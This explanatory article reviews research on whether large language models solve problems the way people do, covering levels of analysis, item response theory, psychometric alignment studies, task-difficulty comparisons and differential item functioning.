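# Whether large language models solve problems the way humans do

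## What it would mean for a model to solve problems as people do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now match or beat people on many tests of reasoning. In 2025 some reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*. But a model and a person can get the same score in different ways, so psychologists and computer scientists have begun to compare their strategies, meaning the sequences of operations that take them from a problem to an answer.

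Two children can get the same score on a test by using different strategies. On a test of twenty questions, each asking which of two decimals is larger, one child might use the general rule of comparing the digits place by place, tenths before hundredths. Another might pick whichever decimal has more digits. If the teacher happened to write only questions in which the longer decimal is larger, such as 0.75 against 0.5 or 0.862 against 0.3, both children would score twenty out of twenty. But the second child would get a question such as 0.45 against 0.6 wrong. That child is using an unintended rule, one that fits the examples but that the teacher never meant to test. Language models sometimes solve abstract puzzles by such rules too.

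The best-known real case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. He was stopping when the people around him gave small involuntary signs that he had reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, brings up the horse as a warning for AI research.

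### Six senses of "the same way"

Two solvers can give the same answers, find the same items hard, make the same mistakes, spread their effort the same way, report the same steps, or carry out the same computation internally. Agreement in one of these doesn't guarantee agreement in the next, as examples with decimals show.

Comparing answers in practice usually means comparing total scores, which can match even when two children find different items difficult. Suppose a teacher replaces five items on a twenty-item decimal comparison test with ones where the shorter decimal is larger. A child who always picks the decimal with more digits now gets those five wrong and scores fifteen. A child who knows the general rule but loses track on the five longest numbers might also score fifteen.

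When children sort three decimals from smallest to largest, some believe that a longer decimal is always larger, and others believe that a shorter one is. Both groups sort 0.31, 0.52 and 0.17 correctly, because the lengths are equal. Both fail on 0.3, 0.45 and 0.125, where the correct order is 0.125, 0.3, 0.45. The first group answers 0.3, 0.45, 0.125, and the second answers 0.125, 0.45, 0.3. An examiner who records only right and wrong sees the same difficulty profile for both groups and misses that their mistakes are different.

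People can also make the same mistakes but take different amounts of time. Suppose two children are asked which of two decimals is larger. One picks the decimal with more digits, while the other reads the digits after the point as a whole number and picks 0.45 over 0.6 because 45 is larger than 6. Both methods give the same answers when the decimals differ in length and neither has a zero straight after the point. But the first child should slow down as the decimals get longer, and the second when the two whole numbers are close.

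Solvers' reports of how they reached an answer are even less reliable. Of two children who take equally long, one may explain that 45 is more than 6 while the other repeats what the teacher said about tenths and hundredths. Two children who write the same sentence about tenths may also have solved the problem differently, since a solver can use one method and describe another.

Cognitive psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (2022) presents the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms for it. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Even weak equivalence requires more than a matching test score, because it covers every possible input and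 a test might cover twenty. To test whether weakly equivalent systems are also strongly equivalent, Pylyshyn looked at which problems are harder for each system, what errors it makes and what intermediate steps it goes through.

Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s show how response times can help distinguish strategies that produce the same answers. People memorized a short list, then saw a probe item and said whether it had been on the list. They could answer correctly by scanning the whole list every time or by stopping at a match. If each comparison takes time *c* and the list has *n* items, a full scan takes *cn*, whether the answer is yes or no. A scan that stops at a match takes *cn* for a "no" and on average *c*(*n* + 1)/2 for a "yes", so each extra item should add half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. Sternberg found that each extra item added about the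 same time to both, as expected if people scan the whole list.

### Marr's three levels

This field also relies on vocabulary from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers which problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementational level is the physical machinery.

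Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, because a bill should come to the same total whatever order the items are rung up in. The procedure might be to add the rightmost digits first and carry. The machinery might be gears or transistors. A child who follows the same procedure on paper uses neurons instead.

In these terms, the digit counter in the school test differs from the place-value child at the top level because she is solving a different problem. She works out which string is longer, which gives the right answers on those twenty items. The child who pads 0.6 to 0.60 and then compares 60 with 45 solves the same problem as the place-value child by a different procedure.

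*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for studying models by level. At the computational level, researchers reason from what training rewards. At the algorithmic level, they use behavior, such as systematic errors and judgments of similarity. At the implementational level, they record and alter the activity of artificial neurons. Most of the dispute about human-like problem solving is about the algorithmic level, and difficulty, mistakes, effort and reported steps are all indirect signs of the algorithm.

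Pylyshyn's full standard requires a match down to the basic operations of the system. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) set that standard aside as out of reach for comparing brains with current language models. They propose a match on seven features of activity instead, such as repeated trial and revision or responsiveness to the material. This standard seems too loose here. By their own account, honeybee swarms and slime molds go through the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision, so a match on that cycle wouldn't show whether a model compares decimals by place value. It is more useful to ask whether models and people take the same steps on a given kind of problem, even if the underlying systems differ.

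### Language models, reasoning models and tests

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Developers train the model on huge amounts of text to predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting billions of numerical parameters to improve the predictions. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Further training on instructions and on people's ratings of its outputs makes the model answer requests instead of just continuing the text.

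That training objective affects how the model behaves. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. A person would count 29 letters about as accurately as 30.

A reasoning model is a language model with extra training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, that teaches it to write out intermediate work before it answers. This intermediate text is its reasoning trace, and the tokens in the trace are its reasoning tokens. Writing them gives the model more computation to work with. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points to theoretical results that a model which must answer at once cannot solve many problems that need a sequence of steps. The same model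 can go from failing a problem to solving it by writing a longer trace. Researchers comparing models with people can use the length of a trace as a measure of effort and its content as a set of reported steps. However, Richardson and colleagues consider the trace at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation that produced the answer.

A psychometric test is a set of items whose total score is supposed to measure an ability, such as vocabulary or spatial reasoning, that extends beyond those items. Test designers establish the link between score and ability with data, nearly all of which come from people. They check which items people tend to get right together and whether the score predicts how people do elsewhere. They often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate each answer to the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

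Keller and Eisenmann see reason to doubt that the link carries over. They discuss tests of whether someone can track another person's false belief. In a classic version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed one detail by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed examples of the original but often failed the changed version, still answering that the character believed the bag held chocolate. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared once the text explained what a person can see through a transparent bag. The failures may therefore have had less to do with tracking beliefs than with working out what the character could see.

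### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists commonly distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can compute, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet babies also stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall but lack the motor control to show it.

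A test score can overstate or understate ability. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They argue that researchers studying language models mostly worry about the first case, questioning whether a good score reflects real ability but treating a bad score as proof of inability.

Firestone's remedy is the "species-fair" comparison. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. This can overturn a result. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where the model has to match "holds" to "man" despite the words between them. The models scored below chance, and people generally do better. But the people in such experiments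 had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that Andrew Lampinen gave two versions of the model Chinchilla two example sentences before the task. The smaller version then did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the structures.

Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone gives the example of image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Neither poor eyesight in the human viewers nor an awkward set of response options could explain that gap. Cases like this show why the distinction has to be tested, because someone can always blame a failure on one more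 obstacle. That explanation gains support only when a researcher removes the obstacle and tests again.

Whether a model solves problems well is also a separate question from whether it solves them as people do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one cannot be general. The child who pads decimals with zeros never gets one wrong, even if nobody else in the class uses that method. A model could likewise be entirely reliable without working as people do, and one that works very much as they do could make all the same mistakes.

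### Other people as the yardstick

There is usually no single human way to solve a problem. In a class of thirty, ten children might compare decimals by place value, ten might think longer decimals are larger, and ten might think shorter ones are larger. Asked which of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.125 is largest, the three groups would answer 0.45, 0.125 and 0.3 respectively. Two children picked at random would agree 31% of the time (9 chances in 29). A model that goes by place value would agree with a random child 33% of the time, about as often as the children agree with each other. If the standard were instead an ideal pupil who always goes by place value, two thirds of the children would not match it.

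A careful study therefore first measures how well people agree with one another, and then whether a model agrees with people about as well. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the opposite habit "anthropofabulation": scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human ability. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) calls for measuring people as rigorously as the algorithm.

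When a model is compared with people, the choice of people matters, because two groups of people can differ more from each other than one of them differs from the model. Lappin reports a 2024 study of inference between sentences from computer science papers, scored out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Experts scored 89.33 and non-experts 79.78. The best model, an older one called RoBERTa that was specially trained for the task, scored 77.2. It was less than three points below the non-experts, who were more than nine points below the experts.

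### Why it matters

The most familiar reason to ask whether models solve problems as people do is to interpret their exam results. When a person passes a hard exam, others reasonably expect a good deal of related ability, because in people these abilities tend to come together. According to Inframethodology's blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that this inference fails for machines. A child who uses place value to answer twenty decimal questions correctly will manage the twenty-first. Whether a model with the same score will do so depends on its strategy, which can't be determined from the score.

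Some researchers would also like to use models in place of human participants, which would be faster and far cheaper than recruiting people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns against reading too much into matching outputs, because very different systems can produce the same ones. This matters in practice because researchers would want to use models for new experiments, and a model that reproduces the results of old experiments may still respond differently from people in new ones.

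People who work with models also have to guess where the models will fail. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, study how people use an AI's performance on one task to predict its performance on another. People make such guesses about a colleague from a lifetime of knowing what humans find hard. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can presumably count to 29. If the order of difficulty is different for a model, that experience becomes a poor guide, and a user may check the steps that look hard but miss an error in one that looks easy.

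## Are the same questions hard for models and for people?

The simplest measure of how hard a question is for a group is the share of the group that gets it wrong, but that share also depends on the group's ability. For example, 40% of nine-year-olds and 95% of fifteen-year-olds might correctly say which of 0.45 and 0.6 is larger, even though the question is the same. Models and people also differ in overall ability, so researchers who compare what is hard for each usually use item response theory (IRT), which estimates difficulty and ability together.

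### The item response formula

The two-parameter version of IRT gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where exp is the exponential function, *θ* (theta) is the test taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The remaining symbol, *a*, is the item's discrimination: how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

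A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, someone one unit more able has a 73% chance and someone one unit less able has a 27% chance. If *a* is 2, those chances become 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two people more sharply.

Software fits the formula by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. The formula uses only the difference between *θ* and *b*, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted answers. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, and they usually choose the group's average ability. When they fit people and models separately, a difficulty of 0 means that the average person has an even chance of answering correctly in the human results, and that the average model does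 in the model results.

Many studies of language models use the one-parameter version, or Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination. It gives stable estimates from fewer answers.

### Psychometric alignment

In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) measure how closely item difficulty for models matches item difficulty for people. They collect answers to the same items from many people and from many runs of a model, fit the Rasch model to each group separately to estimate how hard each item is, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of difficulties. A correlation of 1 means the two sets increase together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

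To show that equal scores can hide differences in which questions are hard, researchers took real pupils' answers to a mathematics test and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil's total stayed the same, so the distribution of scores did too. But the question difficulties calculated from the shuffled answers had almost no correlation with the real ones (0.07).

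Even when questions are equally hard for two groups, the measured correlation between their difficulties falls short of 1, because each difficulty is estimated from a limited number of answers. When He-Yueya and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 students for whom 50 items had exactly the same difficulties, the correlation was about 0.95. It stayed there when one group was less able, but fell to 0.81 when 10 of the items had different difficulties in the two groups. The researchers therefore correlated one sample of people with others, for comparison with the models.

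Their data came from three domains. Eedi, an online learning platform, supplied answers from 2,287 pupils in England, mostly 11 or 12 years old, to 573 multiple-choice mathematics questions. WordBank contains parents' reports of which words, from a list of 680, their children can say at 16 to 30 months old. The third dataset came from English speakers learning Spanish vocabulary on the app Duolingo. They tested models on 50 items from each domain.

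The researchers first pooled ten open models of different sizes on the mathematics questions, hoping that a mixture of weak and strong models would resemble a mixture of pupils. The pool agreed with pupils far less than samples of pupils agreed with each other. The researchers then tried persona prompts based on details of real students, such as "Pretend that you are an 11-year-old student." The most effective prompt for mathematics also told the model to decide whether such a pupil would struggle and, if so, to give a plausible wrong answer.

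| Domain | Between samples of people | Best persona prompt | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Eedi) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| First words (WordBank) | 0.97 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Spanish vocabulary (Duolingo) | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Persona prompts got models about 60% of the way to human agreement, but the more capable models often did worse. GPT-4 reached only 0.20 in mathematics, 0.30 on first words and 0.27 in Spanish, below the much smaller Llama-8b in all three. With one of the prompts, GPT-3.5 answered the WordBank items so uniformly that no IRT model would fit.

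He-Yueya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, training them further on students' personas and past answers, then tested them on new students and new items. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt only on WordBank, where the best fine-tuned model did about as well as an estimate from the records of 10 to 20 real children. It brought no improvement over prompting in mathematics or Spanish.

### Relative and absolute alignment

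A correlation measures how closely the pattern of difficulty matches between people and a model, regardless of how hard the questions are overall for each. Suppose five questions have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for people, and −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1 for a model. The two easiest questions are in reverse order for the model, and so are the two hardest. The products of the paired difficulties add up to 8 and the squares in each list add up to 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8.

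If every question were 2 units easier for the model, its difficulties would be −3, −4, −2, 0 and −1. The correlation would still be 0.8, because the pattern is the same, but the model's difficulties would be further from people's overall. This distance is usually measured by the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The squared differences would be 1, 9, 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.8, so the error would rise from 0.9 to about 2.2.

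The correlation measures relative alignment, which is agreement about which questions are harder than others. The error measures absolute alignment, which is agreement about how hard each question is. A model can also do well on the error alone. If all five questions had a difficulty of 0 for the model, the error would be 1.4, lower than the shifted model's 2.2, even though the model wouldn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

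Relative alignment is more informative than absolute alignment about whether models solve problems as people do, because a model that is simply better than people at everything would show the 2-unit shift. Absolute alignment matters to test publishers who hope to replace the expensive trials of new questions on hundreds of people, since they need to know how many real students will get each question right.

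Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024) found both kinds of result in an early study of college algebra, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*. They gave six models 20 textbook questions on linear equations and collected 150 sets of answers from each model. They then compared the difficulties fitted to these answers with those from American undergraduates, at least 99 of whom had answered each question.

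| Who answered | Correlation with all undergraduates | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 2.27 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.68 | 2.67 |
| Command R Plus | 0.65 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 4.03 |
| Llama 2 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 50 of the undergraduates | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Llama 2 had the smallest error of any model but no correlation with people. GPT-3.5 had the highest correlation, but its error was more than three times that of the 50 undergraduates. That comparison slightly favors the undergraduates, because they were part of the full group. The correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 questions. A 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.6 to 0.93.

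The runs of any one model varied too little in ability to represent a class of students. The undergraduates' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98, and no model's exceeded 0.58. Liu and colleagues therefore tried combining 50 undergraduates with 50 sets of model answers, drawn from the six models in proportions chosen to fit the human data. Compared with estimates from the 50 undergraduates alone, estimates from the mixture were slightly better at ranking the questions by difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.93 against 0.89) but slightly worse at measuring how difficult each one was (an error of 0.71 against 0.55). These models have since been superseded, and newer ones would get nearly all 20 questions right.

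### Results on larger exams

The high correlations found on algebra did not appear in larger and more varied tests. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. It used 549 questions in reading, US history and economics from a national assessment of American schoolchildren, and 504 reading questions for learners of English.

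The researchers read off the probability each model gave to each of the four answer letters, instead of running the model many times. They treated 70% on the correct letter as if 70% of a class had chosen it. The larger models put almost all the probability on one letter, as no real class would, so the researchers corrected for this with temperature scaling. This method divides a model's raw scores for the options by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If the correct option scores 4 and the other three score 0, the correct one gets 95% at a temperature of 1 but only 48% at a temperature of 4. For each model and each set of questions, the researchers picked the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the human ones. They then tested the models on those same questions, so the results are a best case.

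The correlations between a model's probability of answering correctly and the share of people who answered correctly were mostly weak. They were highest on the easiest set of reading questions for learners of English, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. In a further analysis, which used an item response theory formula with an extra parameter for lucky guesses, some models were more confident on the history questions that nine- and ten-year-olds found harder. Neither a model's size nor its family made a clear difference to the correlations. Temperature scaling could hardly have improved them, since it mainly changes how confident a model is overall, which helps with absolute alignment instead.

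Säuberli and colleagues found that the 18 sets of model probabilities resembled each other much more than any of them resembled people's answers, so random noise is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. The features that made questions easier or harder for models in general were mostly different from those that affected schoolchildren.

Part of the explanation may be that models have too much knowledge. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, more than 4,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge reading test for learners of English, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They treated the models as a class of 21 students and fitted a Rasch model to their answers to estimate how hard each question was for them. The rank correlation with human difficulty,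 which compares only the order of the questions, was 0.13 for medicine, about 0.3 for both language tests and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Difficult medical questions are often about rare facts, and a model trained on the textbooks may have no more trouble with a rare disease than with a common one.

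This also weakens the measurement. If every test taker answers a question correctly, the results don't show how easy it is. On three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models were right, so in a Rasch analysis those questions can take only three different difficulty values. With so little variation, the correlation was bound to be low. But a ceiling can't be the only cause. The correlation was lower for the Cambridge questions than for SAT mathematics, even though only 36% of the Cambridge questions were that easy for the models, compared with 55% in SAT mathematics.

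### Predicting what people will find hard

A model can predict that people will find a question hard even if it rarely fails the question itself, just as a mathematics teacher can find fractions easy and still know that half the class will get them wrong. Only the model's failures bear directly on how it solves problems, because its predictions show what it has learned about people, perhaps from textbooks and teachers' forums.

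Studies easily confuse which questions a model gets wrong with which ones it predicts people will get wrong, particularly when they use personas. He-Yueya and colleagues gave fine-tuned models a word and a description of a child, and the models answered "Correct" or "Incorrect" to predict whether the child could say the word. These answers did not depend on the models' own vocabulary.

Li and colleagues showed each model exam questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult each would be for students. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and the actual difficulty for students averaged 0.28 across models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 got 0.34. The stronger models mostly rated the questions too easy and kept their ratings within a narrow range. They also agreed with each other more than with the student data, which Li and colleagues call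 a "machine consensus".

They describe the models' own failures as an even worse guide to how hard people find a question than the models' predictions, but their figures support this only in part. The correlations based on failures average 0.28 across the four exams, the same as the average for predictions, though the best predictors did clearly better.

If a model based its difficulty ratings on how well it would do itself, it should rate the questions it fails as harder than the ones it passes. Li and colleagues checked this by pairing questions a model got wrong with questions it got right and counting how often the failed one had the higher rating. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 56%, and GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 67%. So the ratings had little to do with which questions the models got wrong, and a model that predicts well which questions people find hard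 need not find the same ones hard.

### Making models answer like a class of students

When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a student with limited mastery, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings over several such roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, since the individual roles were erratic.

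A label like "weak student" doesn't specify what the student doesn't know. Zhou, Liu and colleagues included this information in the prompt in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (July 2026). They used 15 fraction-subtraction questions that 536 middle-school students had answered decades earlier. Earlier researchers had broken the test down into five skills. One is borrowing. To work out 4⅓ − 2⅔, for example, a student has to take 1 from the 4 and turn it into thirds. A student may have or lack each skill, which gives 32 possible profiles, and the prompt described one of these to the model in plain words.

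They compared three conditions in eight model setups. In the first, the model had only to predict a typical student's answers. In the second, it received profiles drawn at random. In the third, the profiles came in the proportions estimated for the real students. Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, improved the most:

| Condition | Rank correlation with human difficulty | Root-mean-square error |
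|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| Random profiles | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Profiles in human proportions | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Random profiles also made the answers more varied. Without profiles, 536 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 5 different patterns of right and wrong answers, and nearly two thirds of the runs got every answer right. With random profiles there were 133 patterns, compared with 267 among the real students. Weaker models gained less. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the rank correlation fell from 0.54 without profiles to 0.42 with random ones. Mistral Small 3.2 reached 0.74 but with an error of 3.4, so it got the order of difficulty roughly right even though its difficulty levels were far off.

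This is promising for a test publisher, although it rests on only 15 questions from one much-studied test, and the proportions in the third condition came from the same students the model was supposed to match. It is much weaker evidence that models and people find the same questions hard. If the prompt describes a student who can't borrow and the model answers as that student would, the questions that need borrowing will appear hard. The order of difficulty then comes from the earlier researchers' analysis of human skills. The model contributes by working out which mistakes a student would make without a skill that the model itself has.

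Zhou and colleagues review several other attempts, with similar results. Telling a model to imitate a numerical ability level had almost no effect until Scarlatos and co-authors fine-tuned models to do it in 2025. In 2026 Acquaye and co-authors had models play students at the four official achievement levels of the American school assessment, in realistic proportions. The resulting order of difficulty for mathematics questions correlated with the order for real students at 0.75 to 0.82.

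### Easy for people, hard for models

Exams contain very few questions that people find easy and models get wrong. In the four exams that Li and colleagues used, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people were ones that more than half the models got wrong. But exam writers leave out questions that are trivial for adults, such as how many mugs are on a table, so exams can't show whether models fail those.

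*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that look easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To be accepted, a question had to look easy for people without special knowledge, and at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four similar questions, each family built from one accepted question.

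Because of that filter, the exam can't show how often models fail on easy questions or yield a fair correlation. It does show that such questions exist, though by November 2026 they were no longer very hard for the best models. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success, over repeated tries and across the similar questions in a family, the average for those five fell to 86%. The best of them scored 92%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

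*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), a set of 85 visual puzzles, found a much larger gap between models and people. Some of the puzzles ask the solver to count tangled loops or separate regions, which takes repeated looking. Three people averaged 96%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 11%, and Claude Fable 5 solved under 4%. The few puzzles that one model solved were mostly not the ones another solved. Models may agree about difficulty mainly on the kind of written material they have all trained on.

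Pictures also complicate the best evidence so far that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for some models as for people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. In another, the solver sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Eleven people and ten models took these two tests in ten versions, some in text and some in pictures, some easy and some hard.

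The researchers then asked whether the versions that were harder for people were also harder for each model. Two people's difficulty rankings typically had a rank correlation of about 0.79. The correlation with people's rankings was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5, both within the human range. It was near zero or negative for the other eight models.

The two high figures are less impressive than they look. People scored higher, on average, on all six versions of the box test than on any of the four versions of the card test. A solver that also found every box version easier than every card version, but otherwise ranked the versions at random, would agree with the human order at about 0.73 on average. The eight low figures may have a simple cause. People did about equally well with boxes in text and boxes in pictures, whereas several models scored close to zero on the hard picture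 version. If a model can't read the pictures, its order of difficulty is bound to differ from a person's, even if it reasons as people do. Comparing individual items within the text versions would be a better test.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The evaluation organization METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the IRT formula, human time corresponds to *b* and the time horizon corresponds to *θ*, which is likewise the difficulty at which the chance of success is 50%. The method makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models.

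On software tasks, this measure has been useful enough to track progress over several years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

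The prediction is less precise for very long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few such tasks, that the human times for them were more often guessed than measured, and that the model had solved nearly everything else.

How long a task takes a person is also a poorer guide to how well a model will do when the kind of task changes. A person needs a few seconds to count the mugs without steam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included much longer tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who knew only how long these tasks take a person would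 have expected too much of the models.

Even where the time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed, it reveals little about how the model solves the task. Suppose a solver has a 1% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step. It will finish 90% of ten-step tasks without such a mistake but only 37% of hundred-step tasks, whatever the steps are. Long tasks would then be harder for both people and models even if the two solved them in completely different ways.

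## Does a test measure the same ability in models and in people?

A correlation between difficulties sums up a whole test in one number, so it can't show which questions work differently for models or whether the test still measures what its designers intended. Test publishers have dealt with both problems for decades when comparing groups of people. For example, a mathematics question told as a long story partly measures reading, so a pupil who is still learning English may get it wrong despite knowing the mathematics.

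Psychometricians say that a test item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups who have the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Fifteen-year-olds do better than nine-year-olds on nearly any question about decimals, but a question shows DIF only if a fifteen-year-old and a nine-year-old who are equally good at mathematics have different chances of getting it right.

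### Comparing test takers of equal ability

To check an item for DIF, researchers first estimate each test taker's ability without using that item, usually by the rest score, which is the number of other items the test taker got right. Including the item would make a group that did badly on it look less able, which would hide part of any DIF. The researchers then sort test takers into levels by rest score, compare the two groups' success on the item within each level, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

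Suppose 200 people and 200 model runs take a test, and researchers split them into a weaker and a stronger group by rest score. On one item they get these results:

| Rest score | People right | People wrong | Model runs right | Model runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Stronger group | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In the weaker group, the odds are 40/60 (0.67) for people and 20/80 (0.25) for the model, so people's odds are about 2.7 times as high. In the stronger group, the odds are 4 for people and 1.5 for the model, and the ratio is again about 2.7.

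Real data rarely give the same ratio at every level. In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way of combining the levels, originally for studies of disease:

α = Σ(*AD*/*T*) / Σ(*BC*/*T*)

At each level, *A* and *B* are the numbers of people who got the item right and wrong, *C* and *D* are the same numbers for model runs, and *T* is the total. The sums run over all levels. In the example, the numerator is 16 + 16 and the denominator is 6 + 6, which gives a ratio of 2.67. A ratio of 1 means no difference. By the usual guidelines, the difference is negligible if the ratio is below 1.5, moderate from 1.5 to 2 and large above 2, so this item puts the model at a large disadvantage.

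Chance is an unlikely explanation. In the weaker group, 60 of the 200 test takers succeeded, so without DIF about 30 of those 60 should be people. The same reasoning gives 70 people in the stronger group, for an expected total of 100. The actual total is 120, and by the Mantel–Haenszel test, the probability of a gap that large without DIF is less than 1 in 10,000.

Matching on ability can reverse the result of a simple comparison. Suppose the success rates stay as they are in the table, but the weaker group has 180 people and 20 model runs, and the stronger group has 20 people and 180 model runs. Then 88 of the 200 people (44%) and 112 of the 200 model runs (56%) succeed. The model looks better on this item overall, even though it does worse than people at both levels of ability.

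Logistic regression does the same job with an equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃(*R* × *G*)

*R* is the rest score, and *G* is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. The coefficient β₂ is the difference between the groups, and β₃ is how much that difference changes as ability rises. If *R* is 0 for the weaker group and 1 for the stronger, the results in the table give a β₂ of −0.98 and a β₃ of 0. The two methods agree, because *e*^(−0.98) = 0.375 = 1/2.67.

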